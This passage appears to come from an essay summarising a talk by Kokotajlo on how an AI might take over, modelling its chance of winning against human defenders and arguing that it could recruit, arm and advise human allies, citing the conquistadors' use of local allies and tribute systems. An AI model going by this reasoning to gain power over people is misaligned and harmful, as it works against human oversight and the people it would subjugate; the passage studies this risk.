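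An AI's chance of winning would depend heavily on whether it could make its allies more capable. Suppose it has 1 unit of effort with k = 100 and faces 1,000 units of defence on a single front, with b = 3 and r = 1. Its chance of winning is 3%. If a tenth of the defenders join it but fight no better, its chance rises only to 7%. If its advice and equipment make them as effective per unit as the AI itself, its chance rises to 79%. Kokotajlo suggests that fairly simple improvements, such as rifles that fire only when they will hit the target, could give an AI's human allies a large advantage.

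The AI would still have to find people willing to join it. Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence helps much with persuasion, and point out that an adult's greater intelligence is of limited use in getting a toy away from a child. But an attacker does not need to persuade everyone, and it can offer money or help against a rival to people who already want them. The conquistadors' allies also did not have to accept a new way of life immediately. One participant in the discussion after Kokotajlo's talk noted that the Spanish initially left most local rulers in place and collected tribute through the existing system.
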